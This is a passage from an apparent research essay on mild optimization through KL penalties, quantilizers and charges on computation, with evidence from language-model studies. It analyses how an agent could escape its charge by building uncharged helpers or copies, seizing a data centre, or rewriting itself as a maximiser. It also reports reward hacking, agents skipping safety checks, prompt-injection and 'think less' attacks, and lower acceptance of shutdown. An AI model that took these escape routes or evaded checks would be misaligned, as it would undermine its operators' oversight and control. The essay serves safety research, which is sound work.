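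The result depends on the scores having a maximum. Suppose the designer believes the maximum is 1 and sets the charge to 1, with M = 10. If the proxy then gives the aeroplane a score above 2, the gain exceeds the charge and the agent uses the aeroplane every time. When the designer is wrong about the maximum, this charge fails at a lower score than the KL price of 0.1, which works up to 2.8. A designer who imposes the cap directly does not need to know the maximum.

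How good these rules look also depends on how success is measured. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) judges methods by average true reward and recommends a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which belongs to the order-2 case. Sriraman and Block judge by win rate, which is how often a reply beats one from the default. They prove that well-tuned best-of-n is close to the best possible by this measure, and the χ² penalty can do arbitrarily worse than their own rule. Win rate is a poor guide to rare disasters because it counts a catastrophic reply as one lost comparison.

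### When a check accepts wrong answers

In 2026, much of the work on reward hacking (raising the proxy score without doing the task) concerned tasks where a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise, so no act can have an enormous score and the problem of heavy tails disappears.

A KL price keeps rare cheating rare, but it does not fix cheating that is already common. It makes every answer that passes more likely by the same factor, so the proportion of wrong answers among those that pass stays the same as in the original model. Suppose the original model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and a wrong one that passes 5% of the time. As the price falls towards zero, the trained model gives correct answers 80% of the time and wrong ones that pass 20% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do the same.

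Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this limit is general. No correction that uses only the checker's verdicts, such as a KL penalty, can guarantee less cheating without also losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the wrong answers that pass the checker were swapped, the training record would be identical, so a correction that removed the cheating in one case would remove the correct answers in the other. They propose auditing some of the accepted answers for real correctness. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced cheating and made correct answers more common.

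A penalty can preserve cheating that training would have removed. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training one model on many prompts together made it cheat less. Raising the penalty to 0.3 per nat held the model to its original mix of answers and cancelled this benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Developers sometimes loosen the penalty by resetting the default to the current model partway through training. In theory, training in k such stages has the same effect as dividing the price by k, as it did for the car painter whose habits became its default. But in the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), the model trained with resets reached a significantly higher true reward than a model trained in a single stage. The paper attributes this to the path that training takes, which the formula for the final policy leaves out.

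The formula is less encouraging for rare disasters. At a price of 0.1, ten stages lower the aeroplane's tipping point from 2.8 to about 1.2. Resets also weaken a cap, because the increases in probability multiply across stages, as they do over a sequence of decisions. With q = 0.1, nine stages could make a one-in-a-billion act certain.

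## Whether the agent can escape the charge

Developers loosen the penalty when they reset the default. A capable agent might also find ways to loosen it, because avoiding a charge raises its score, just as doing the task better would.

The most direct way for an agent to escape the charge is to have another system do its thinking. In the ticket model, an agent that is charged 0.02 per draw makes five draws on average and gets a net value of 0.80 per task. Suppose it can set up a helper whose draws are not charged to it, and for each task the helper makes a thousand draws and hands over the best plan, which is worth 0.999 on average. If setting up the helper takes as much thought as a hundred draws, the agent is charged 2 and recovers this after eleven tasks. From then on the agent does hardly any thinking itself, but it and its helper together optimize far harder than it did alone.

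The helper could be a copy of the agent. A commenter on *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* points out that an agent with a charge on its thinking wants only its own thinking to be efficient, so it has a reason to build a copy without the charge. A designer could extend the charge to helpers and successors, but Kinniment considers this very difficult to specify. The charge should cover thinking the agent delegates, but not all the thinking people will do in future. If the car painter asks a body shop for advice, someone has to decide whether the shop's thinking counts. If the charge covers all the thinking the agent causes, the agent has a reason to stop people from thinking about its work.

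According to Arbital, the optimizing power of anything the agent builds should count against the agent's mildness, though building a helper as mild as itself might be allowed. Arbital gives installing a thermostat as a borderline case, because a thermostat forces part of the world to a particular temperature but is hardly a second agent.

Penalties on side effects have the same loophole. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* analyses penalties that compare the actual state of the world with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its latest turn. After building a subagent, the agent can do nothing on every later turn, so the two states are the same and the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. Only the steps that led to building the subagent can be penalised. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, this leaves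 the subagent free to maximise. A charge on the agent's own draws fails in the same way, since an agent that makes no draws incurs no charge.

### Cheaper thinking

The agent can also keep thinking for itself but reduce the charge. If the designer ties the charge to money, energy or time, better chips or cheaper electricity will lower the charge per draw. Cutting it from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the agent's net value from 0.80 to 0.98, a gain of 0.18 per task. An agent that expects to do 1,000 tasks would therefore sacrifice up to 180 units of utility for the cut.

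A satisficer with a level of 0.8 would give up nothing to lower the charge on draws, because the charge plays no part in its decisions. A maximiser whose draws are already free would also gain nothing from lowering it. So a charge meant to make an agent optimize mildly can give the agent a new reason to gather resources.

Raising the charge strengthens this reason. Suppose the agent can try to take over a data centre, which would cut the charge for each draw to a hundredth. If it fails, its operators shut it down and it scores zero on every task. The last column gives the chance of success above which the attempt is worthwhile.

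| Charge per draw | Average draws | Net value per task | Gain per task from a charge 100 times lower | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 63% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 82% |
| 0.005 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 0.0002 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 98% |

The agent charged 0.08 per draw searches least and is the most willing to risk being shut down to escape the charge. It would gain the most from a lower charge and lose the least if its operators shut it down.

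A designer can instead write a fixed charge per draw into the objective, regardless of how much money or energy the draw takes. Cheaper chips then don't lower the charge, but the agent can still raise its net value by learning to draw better plans. If it learns to propose only plans worth between 0.5 and 1, its net value rises from 0.80 to 0.86, as much as if the charge had fallen by half. This is ordinary learning, which designers usually want, so they could hardly forbid it.

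### How a leaky charge might protect itself

Kinniment accepts that any charge we can specify will probably have loopholes, and that some of the best plans will exploit them. But the agent has to find these plans first. While it searches, the charge still applies to its thinking, so it tends to take the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably take one of those. Even a charge with loopholes therefore makes the agent less likely to exploit them.

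Suppose one plan in a thousand is an escape plan, and the agent takes such a plan if it draws one. With a charge of 0.02 per draw, a fifth of ordinary plans are good enough to stop at, so the agent escapes in about 0.5% of tasks. With a charge of 0.0002, only a fiftieth are good enough, and it escapes in about 4.8%. A maximiser with no charge would keep drawing until it found an escape plan.

Even a small chance of escape at each step adds up over many steps. If the agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each step, it has a 63% chance of escaping within 100 steps and 95% within 300. To keep the total below 1% over 100 steps, the chance per step must be no more than about one in ten thousand. Kinniment notes that the agent would return to full maximising at the step after a complete escape, so a designer needs a very low chance of escape, a limited number of steps, or some further safeguard.

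Partial escapes can also build on one another. Suppose each escape plan cuts the charge only to a quarter of its current level, which makes the agent search twice as long on later tasks. The first escape comes after about 200 tasks, the second after another 100, the third after another 50 and the fourth after another 25. An observer would see a long period of mild behaviour followed by a rapid change. Kinniment warns of sharp transitions like this and adds that they could also follow a small change in the strength of the charge or in the rewards the agent expects.

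The argument is also weak because an agent may know that an escape exists before finding one. If escaping is worth 180 units over 1,000 tasks and one draw in a thousand leads to it, each draw has an expected gain of about 0.18, nine times the charge of 0.02. The agent therefore refuses every ordinary plan and keeps drawing until it escapes. If the agent has only one task ahead of it, an escape is worth at most 0.2, and looking for one is not worth the charge. A designer can therefore get much of the protection by giving the agent one task at a time and no stake in later ones.

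Kinniment does not expect a straightforward version of the idea to keep real agents mild, but thinks the general direction is worth exploring.

### Satisficers that become maximisers

A satisficer doesn't care about the charge, but it may have little reason to remain a satisficer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong starts from an inequality. If U is the satisficer's utility, then in general

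E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not. Any strategy that would satisfy the satisficer is therefore also available to a maximiser. If the strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, the easiest way for the satisficer to reach its level is to become a maximiser and leave the rest to that agent.

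This shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser, but not that it has to. One commenter asks why it would change if staying as it is already meets its target. Another answers with the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, so her expected total is (8 + 10)/2 = 9, and rewriting herself as one would therefore meet the target.

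The example works only if Sally's target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. If the target is 8.5 or less, she already expects enough paperclips without rewriting herself. If it is above 9, she would turn down the 9 paperclips anyway, so rewriting herself would change nothing.

Other commenters point out that Sally doesn't need to rewrite herself if she can choose a whole strategy before the coin toss, because she can decide then to refuse the 9 paperclips. Armstrong takes this as further support, since such a satisficer would already behave as a maximiser. But it would do so only when nothing short of maximising meets the target. When several strategies meet it, the satisficer can still choose among them by whatever rule it used before.

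A third objection is that Armstrong's utility function leaves out satisfaction. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, her expected utility is 8.5 whether she accepts 9 or holds out for 10, so she has no reason to change. Armstrong replies that such an agent is just a bounded maximiser, and the two sides eventually agree that they mean different things by "satisficer".

Arbital's weaker claim, that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, survives these objections. A satisficer approves of its own way of thinking and of building another satisficer, but it also approves of building a maximiser, because nothing in its rule counts against doing so.

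A cost-sensitive optimizer can have a reason not to replace itself with an agent that optimizes harder. If it is charged for all of its successor's draws, switching to an agent that makes a thousand draws per task would cost 20 to gain 0.2. It would refuse, and it would resist anyone who tried to change its rule in this way. If it is charged only for its own draws, the same replacement is worth nearly 0.2 per task, so it has every reason to go ahead. Its stability therefore depends on whether the accounting includes its successor's draws. Even with perfect accounting, it still wants cheaper computation.

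A quantilizer may also give a high rank to rewriting itself as a maximiser, but its cap limits the probability of that plan like any other. If the default includes this rewrite once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most once in 100,000. Over 1,000 tasks, the chance that it ever does so is at most about 1%.

### Whether mild agents seek power

The charge itself gives the agent a reason to gather computing power. Some theorems suggest that agents, including mild ones, will tend to seek power for most goals they could have. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser goes left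 in only two of the six possible orders.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the pattern doesn't require maximising. One set of outcomes may contain n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of the ghost. Of all the ways to rearrange any utility function's values among the outcomes, at least n times as many then make the agent favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. This holds for maximisers, satisficers that choose at random among acceptable options, and quantilizers with a uniform default. It also holds for Boltzmann-rational agents, which choose like an agent charged per nat for departing from a uniform default, and even for agents that minimise utility. Staying alive and gaining power usually open up more outcomes than they close off, so most arrangements make the agent favour them.

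The proof for quantilizers swaps two outcomes along with their utilities, and works only if the swap leaves the default unchanged, as it always does when the default is uniform. The table compares a uniform default with one that goes left 98% of the time and reaches each fruit 1% of the time. Both quantilizers have q = 0.5, and the satisficer accepts anything worth at least 3.

| Agent | Chance of going left if the ghost is worth 10 | If it is worth 5 | If it is worth 0 |
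|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Boltzmann-rational, λ = 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | Almost 0 |
| Satisficer | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, uniform default | 67% | 33% | 0 |
| Quantilizer, 98% default | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Pays 1 per nat, 98% default | Almost 100% | 40% | 0.4% |

With the 98% default, the quantilizer prefers to go left in all six arrangements, so the theorem's conclusion fails. It would fail for any q above 0.04, and multiplying the utilities by a thousand would make no difference. The agent charged for departing from the same default still prefers fruit in four of the six arrangements. It would prefer to go left in all six if the charge were 10 per nat, but not if the utilities were then multiplied by a large enough number.

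Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but don't prove, that their result extends to some non-uniform defaults, namely those that make every outcome in the larger set at least as likely as every outcome in the smaller one. A careful designer would choose a default that favors outcomes in the smaller set. But if that default makes the agent shut itself down nearly every time, the agent is of little use, and its operators would probably run it again until it did something. The risk then depends on how much of the default's remaining probability falls on plans that seek power.

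The first four rows of the table all average one third, the same as an agent that ignored utility and picked an outcome at random. The theorem counts outcomes, so it isn't evidence that mild agents seek power as hard as maximisers do. Turner and Tadepalli say that capability matters. A learning algorithm that can't leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge under any reward function has no tendency to leave it. An agent that searches very little may be harmless for the same reason.

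### The critics of the theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the last would support fears of catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

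Thorstad also objects that the theorems are little help in predicting what designers will actually choose. For example, someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the correct moral values among these options would favour one of the last three, but that is no reason to expect a fairly decent agent to harm her.

Thorstad also objects to an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, in which agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state with no way out. Suppose we replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can count sheep forever but never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. Counting states is a poor guide to a sophisticated agent's behaviour if the agent would see that these states are much alike. If it would instead go to Dreamland, designers have an easy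 way to make it harmless.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments and concludes that neither these arguments nor the theorems establish a strong enough claim. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires have some biases, such as leaving less to chance and preserving their present desires, but that these fall well short of seeking power over everyone else. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (Sharadin) argues that the whole line of reasoning needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

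Tarsney (2025) defends part of the idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counting an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one of two positions offers everything the other does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. Having more money, energy or computing power may come close to giving an agent this kind of advantage, because these resources help with almost any goal.

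Most real choices involve trade-offs, and then we often can't rank the options by how much power they give. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally prefers the first position, where its chance of getting an outcome it likes is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier if agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that would tempt almost any agent unless it already expected to do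 very well without such power or seeking it required large sacrifices.

These disputes are mostly about agents whose goals we don't know. We know part of a cost-sensitive optimizer's goal, because the designer wrote the charge into it. The optimizer's reason to want a lower charge for computation doesn't depend on counting utility functions, so the objections to counting don't undermine that reason.

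Thorstad's distinction between wanting power and pursuing it to the point of catastrophe still applies. Free draws would be worth at most 0.2 per task to an agent that is charged 0.02 per draw, so over 1,000 tasks it would give up at most 200 units to get them. The agent won't harm other people to save 200 units if the proxy counts that harm as a larger loss, but if the proxy leaves the harm out, the agent can cause any amount of it without lowering its score.

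### Charging for physical resources

A commenter on Kinniment's post suggests charging for negentropy instead of computing time or energy, so that the system would be "genuinely bounded". Negentropy measures how far a physical system is from thermal equilibrium, and so how much work it can still do. A charged battery has some, but none is left once the battery is flat and at room temperature. Erasing one bit at room temperature uses up at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of useful energy, no matter who does it or what machine they use.

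Charging for negentropy would prevent the agent from escaping the charge in some ways. A helper also uses negentropy, so delegating its thinking would not reduce the agent's charge if the charge covers both. The agent could still reduce the charge by using more efficient chips, since present-day chips use far more negentropy than the physical minimum, but only down to that minimum.

Charging for a physical resource limits how much of it the agent uses only if the possible gain is also limited. If a task is worth at most 1 and the charge is one billionth per joule of useful energy, the agent will not plan to use more than a billion joules, or about 280 kilowatt-hours. If the proxy has no upper limit, there is no limit to how much energy the agent may find worth using.

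Even 280 kilowatt-hours would run a 700-watt chip for more than two weeks. The agent needs energy to spray and dry the paint and to think, so an energy charge low enough to let it paint the car may also let it think for a very long time.

The designer must also decide whose use of negentropy counts. If only the agent's own use counts, it can set up a helper as before. If everyone's use counts, the agent gains whenever people do less, because almost everything people do uses negentropy. A sealed battery would limit the agent's energy without any accounting, but the agent could still use that energy to build a successor with its own power supply.

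## What a paying agent leaves unexamined, and what language models show

Even an agent that can't escape the charge uses its objective to decide what to think about. Suppose the car painter can test the paint before using it, for a charge of 1. The paint has a 1% chance of giving off fumes that would make a neighbour ill, which the objective counts as a loss of 50. If the agent knew about the fumes, it could switch to another paint without any loss. The test is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 on average, which is less than the charge, so the agent skips it.

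If these numbers are right, skipping the test is reasonable. The agent would run it if the risk were above 2%, or if the loss were above 100. But if the objective understates the loss, the agent may skip a test it should run. If the designers had counted the loss as 5, the agent would test the paint only at a risk above 20%. If they had left out the neighbour, the test would be worth nothing to the agent, which would skip it at any price above zero, even if the paint were almost certainly harmful.

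The charge gives the agent a reason not to find out about the fumes. A maximiser with the same objective and no charge would also use the harmful paint, whether or not it knew about them, but it would lose nothing by finding out, and people reading its records might then notice the problem.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models skip checks that mainly benefit someone else. In the game, each of two agents has a list of options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it has to pay a fee and give up a reward of 0.35 for its own work. In one version, scripted partners ensured that a check was worth 1 to the pair, and Malenfant varied the fee and the model's share of that benefit. At a fee of 0.1, the model gains from checking only if its share is above 45%, although the pair always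 gains.

GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when checking would have left it 0.05 worse off, and always checked when it would have gained 0.05. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, though both had understood the payoffs. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put sparing the other agent an unsafe choice first. But Fable checked much less often in the full game, which had no scripted partners. There it checked 55.6% of the time when checks were free and 5.6% of the time at a fee of 0.15, although the pair would have done better by checking at any fee below 0.30.

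Training can also teach a model to skip checks. Malenfant let a program rewrite the instructions of Muse Spark 1.1, keeping the versions that scored best. Someone who looked only at the success rate, which rose from 22.2% to 100%, would have thought the model had become safer, but the rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training games the unsafe option always had the highest listed value, so the model could follow the new instructions and avoid it without checking. When Malenfant removed this correlation, success fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

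Malenfant's remedy was to train on pairs of games that look identical but hide different hazards, and to reward each check according to the difference it makes. With instructions produced this way, Muse and Opus kept checking and succeeded almost every time, regardless of how the hazards were assigned.

### Warnings that come too late

A charge can also make an agent stop reading evidence. Halpern and Pass consider an agent that has to guess a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It can read a series of signals, each right with a fixed probability above one half. A correct guess earns 1, and each signal costs c to read. They show that after a certain number of signals, reading another costs more than the expected gain. The agent then bases its guess on what it has read and ignores any later signals.

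Suppose the bit says whether the paint is safe, each signal is right 70% of the time, and c is 0.02. The agent does best by reading until the signals for one answer outnumber those for the other by three. This takes 6.4 signals on average, and the agent is then 92.7% sure. If the first three signals are reassuring and the next ten are warnings, it stops before reading any of the warnings. Someone who read all thirteen would be 99.7% sure that the paint was unsafe. If the same signals had come in reverse order, the agent would have read three warnings and put the paint away.

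Two agents can also reach opposite conclusions from the same sequence of signals. Suppose one starts out 70% sure that the paint is safe and the other 70% sure that it is unsafe, as if each had already seen one signal. The sequence is two reassuring signals followed by four warnings. The first agent stops after two signals, convinced that the paint is safe. The second reads all six and stops convinced that it is unsafe. Halpern and Pass offer this as an explanation of belief polarization in people.

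Stopping after three reassurances is correct by the agent's own calculation. If the paint's safety never changes and the signals are independent, ten warnings are very unlikely to follow, and guarding against them isn't worth the charge. But the agent pays for a signal before it knows the signal's content, so the charge for an urgent alarm is the same as for a routine message, and the alarm looks no more worth opening. If the world changes after the agent has stopped reading, its calculation no longer applies, and it won't learn this from the signals. A designer could exempt alarms from the charge if the agent can recognise them without reading everything else.

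Language-model agents that carry over notes from earlier work behave similarly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) studies agents that can verify only two of their stored records before acting. It builds on measurements by Nakayashiki, who found that agents mainly check the records that support their existing plan. They check a record that states a constraint much less often than the same record with the constraint removed. If the unchecked constraint is out of date, the agent acts on it anyway. Reassigning one of the two checks to the critical record removes some of these errors without adding more checks, so the errors come partly from how the agents use the checks they have.

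### Charging language models for reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers try to shorten it, mainly to save money and time. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned Russell and Wefald's value of computation into a training reward. For a question x with the right answer y, a chain of thought z earns

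ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where P is the model's own probability and γ sets the price per token. If thinking raises the chance of the right answer from 20% to 80%, the first two terms come to ln 4, or 1.39. If it raises the chance from 90% to 95%, they come to only 0.05, so on easy questions it pays to think very little. The model wrote four chains for each question, and De Sabbata and colleagues trained it on those that earned more than the average for that question.

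They compared this with ordinary prompting and with STaR, a training method that rewards right answers and doesn't penalize length. The table gives averages over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, prompted to reason | 34.8% | 262 |
| The same, trained with STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| The same, trained with a charge | 50.1% | 171 |
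| Llama, 8 billion parameters, prompted to reason | 56.4% | 254 |
| The same, trained with STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| The same, trained with a charge | 63.5% | 146 |

The charge cut the number of tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR, with no loss of accuracy.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user set the amount of thinking. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each question and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 40,000 mathematics problems. In the version called L1-Exact, the reward is

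(1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

so missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. A right answer earns 0.5 if it uses the whole budget and more if it is shorter, up to a limit of 1. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

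On mathematics, L1-Exact missed its length targets by an average of about 3%. It was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without a length target, and L1-Max was no less accurate. Both models did much better than S1, which cuts the model off when the budget runs out. The gap was 20 to 25 percentage points at 512 and 1,024 tokens, partly because S1 often stops in the middle of an argument. For getting right answers, a hard cap on thinking is therefore a poor substitute for training a model to plan within a budget.

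By 2026, some developers were building a user's "effort" setting partly with charges of this kind. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with a penalty per token that is strongest at the lowest effort level and falls exponentially as the level rises. There is no hard budget, so the model still chooses when to stop. If the benefit of each further token also falls exponentially as the output grows, the model should stop when that benefit has fallen to the size of the penalty, and its preferred length therefore rises linearly with the effort level.

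### Whether effort follows difficulty

De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller of their charged models wrote up to 50.3% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, a bigger difference than the other methods produced. L1-Max also adjusted the length of its output to the problem, and often matched or beat L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens.

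But a uniform charge per token doesn't always direct the most effort to the hardest questions. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and using the whole token limit subtracts 1. If a model would use half the limit on a question and get it right only 30% of the time, it would lose 0.2 on average, so it should give up on that question at once. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained models with a reward of this form, and with an opposite one that increases with length. Neither had the effects one would expect if harder questions simply needed more tokens.

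Some developers therefore lower the charge on hard problems. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the model attempts each problem several times, and the penalty on right answers is smaller when fewer attempts succeed. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalties. A fixed penalty on every step gave the shortest answers but substantially reduced accuracy, especially on competition mathematics. Spreading the penalty evenly over the steps gave 46.3% accuracy with 5,499 tokens, and adapting it to the steps gave 46.5% with 4,367.

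These adjustments measure difficulty by how often the model passes the test. A task that looks easy by this measure may involve a harm that the test doesn't detect. Because the model passes nearly every time, it gets the full charge and learns to examine that task least. The paint test has the same problem when the objective omits the neighbour.

The kind of thinking the charge removes also matters. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) directly penalizes reflection, the passages in which a model goes back over its own work. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that at higher effort, agents can devote a smaller share of their work to reasoning from what they already know and a larger share to looking things up, interpreting results, verifying and recovering from errors. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that evaluation, meaning the agent's checks on its own work,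 changed most with effort. A charge that lowers effort will therefore probably cut checking more than other work. That may do little harm by the usual measures, since the extra checks did not reliably improve results, partly because an agent's own checks can miss what the outside evaluator looks for.

Lower effort also doesn't always save tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents sets of five tasks to solve with tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 3.40 tasks per set at low effort and all five at high effort, but the number of tokens per solved task hardly changed. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at low effort, with 13,274 against 9,741 at medium effort.

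These results are useful for reducing the cost of running a model, but they are weak evidence that a charge makes it optimize mildly. Mild optimization should lower the model's score on the proxy, or at least reduce its efforts to raise that score in unusual ways. A model that gets the same score with half the tokens is still pursuing the proxy as successfully as before.

### Whether less thinking is safer

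The best-known evidence suggests that models behave better when they think more, which counts against the idea that charging them for thinking would make them safer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much they thought. Some attacks hid instructions, such as to answer 42 to an arithmetic problem, in a passage the model had been told to ignore. Others planted instructions in web pages the model had to read. For most attacks with a clear right answer, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought more, although nobody had trained it against these attacks.

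Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content policies, without telling them how much the model was thinking. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of thinking, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Level of thinking | Attacks from other levels that worked | Attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
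| 1 | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 | 19% | 22.6 |

More thinking made the model harder to attack, though most of the improvement against attacks from other levels came by the third level. Zaremba and colleagues also identified a "think less" attack, in which an attacker persuades a model to cut its reasoning short so that other tricks work better. A charge on thinking would help such an attacker by giving the model another reason to think less.

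In one exception, an attacking program that could rephrase harmful requests freely succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. It often removed the sign of bad intent, so that the model's policy no longer clearly forbade an answer. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who decides better with more time but can't repair a badly written law. Similarly, extra thinking helps an agent apply its objective but doesn't supply what the designers left out of it.

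Later in 2025, Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks on which models do worse when they think longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*). In one, a model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought longer. In another, models predicted students' grades. With more thinking, several relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress.

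Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning either by asking the model for different amounts of thinking or by letting it answer five times and ranking the answers by length. The most dramatic result, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30% on the counting task, appeared only in the ranking. A model that is already confused may write more, so the ranking can't show that length caused the errors. Opus 4's fall appeared with both methods, which makes it more convincing.

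They also ran 15 tests of attitudes relevant to safety. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. These are multiple-choice answers about how a model would feel, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. They are weaker evidence about behaviour than the attacks, in which the models either did what an attacker wanted or refused.

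The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Thinking longer usually helped models resist attacks when they had a clear rule to apply, but it sometimes hurt when the task was trivial and irrelevant material could distract them.

Later work supports the first finding, with conditions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, but more reasoning made models less robust if outsiders could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking helps most in models that are already fairly robust. So a charge on thinking might reduce safety more in a well-trained model than in a badly trained one.

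Studies of refusals give mixed results. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that they had to piece together from parts of a long text. The open model GPT-oss-120b responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that four smaller open models had mostly settled whether to refuse before any visible thinking. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal state at the first token, with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. Turning thinking on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the decision changed, three models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both.

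The difference is probably due to how hard the harm was to detect. A model can recognise an openly harmful request at once, so further thought adds little. It has to do some work to see harm that is spread over a long document, and a charge discourages that work.

Other kinds of behaviour vary as much:

- **Honesty.** *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models chose the honest option more often when they had to reason first, and in general more often the longer they reasoned.
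- **Leaving things alone.** *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference that was not significant. Changing the instructions helped more than extra thinking did.
- **Physical safety.** *RT-Safe* (2026) tested models that control a vehicle in real time. The collision count for OpenAI's Sol was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher level.

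The best argument for less thinking may be that long reasoning makes models erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated errors that recur from errors that vary between runs. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their errors that varied. A larger share doesn't mean more errors, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning fails more often. The growing inconsistency also doesn't look like a maximiser pursuing the wrong goal ever more single-mindedly, which is the danger mild optimization is meant to prevent.

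These experiments give little support to the claim that making today's language models think less would make them safer. They don't settle how a charge would affect an agent that searches for extreme ways to raise a flawed proxy, because most of them measured how well models follow rules or answer questions. But a designer who adds a charge to prevent extreme plans should expect it to remove some useful caution too.

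### Letting effort rise with the stakes

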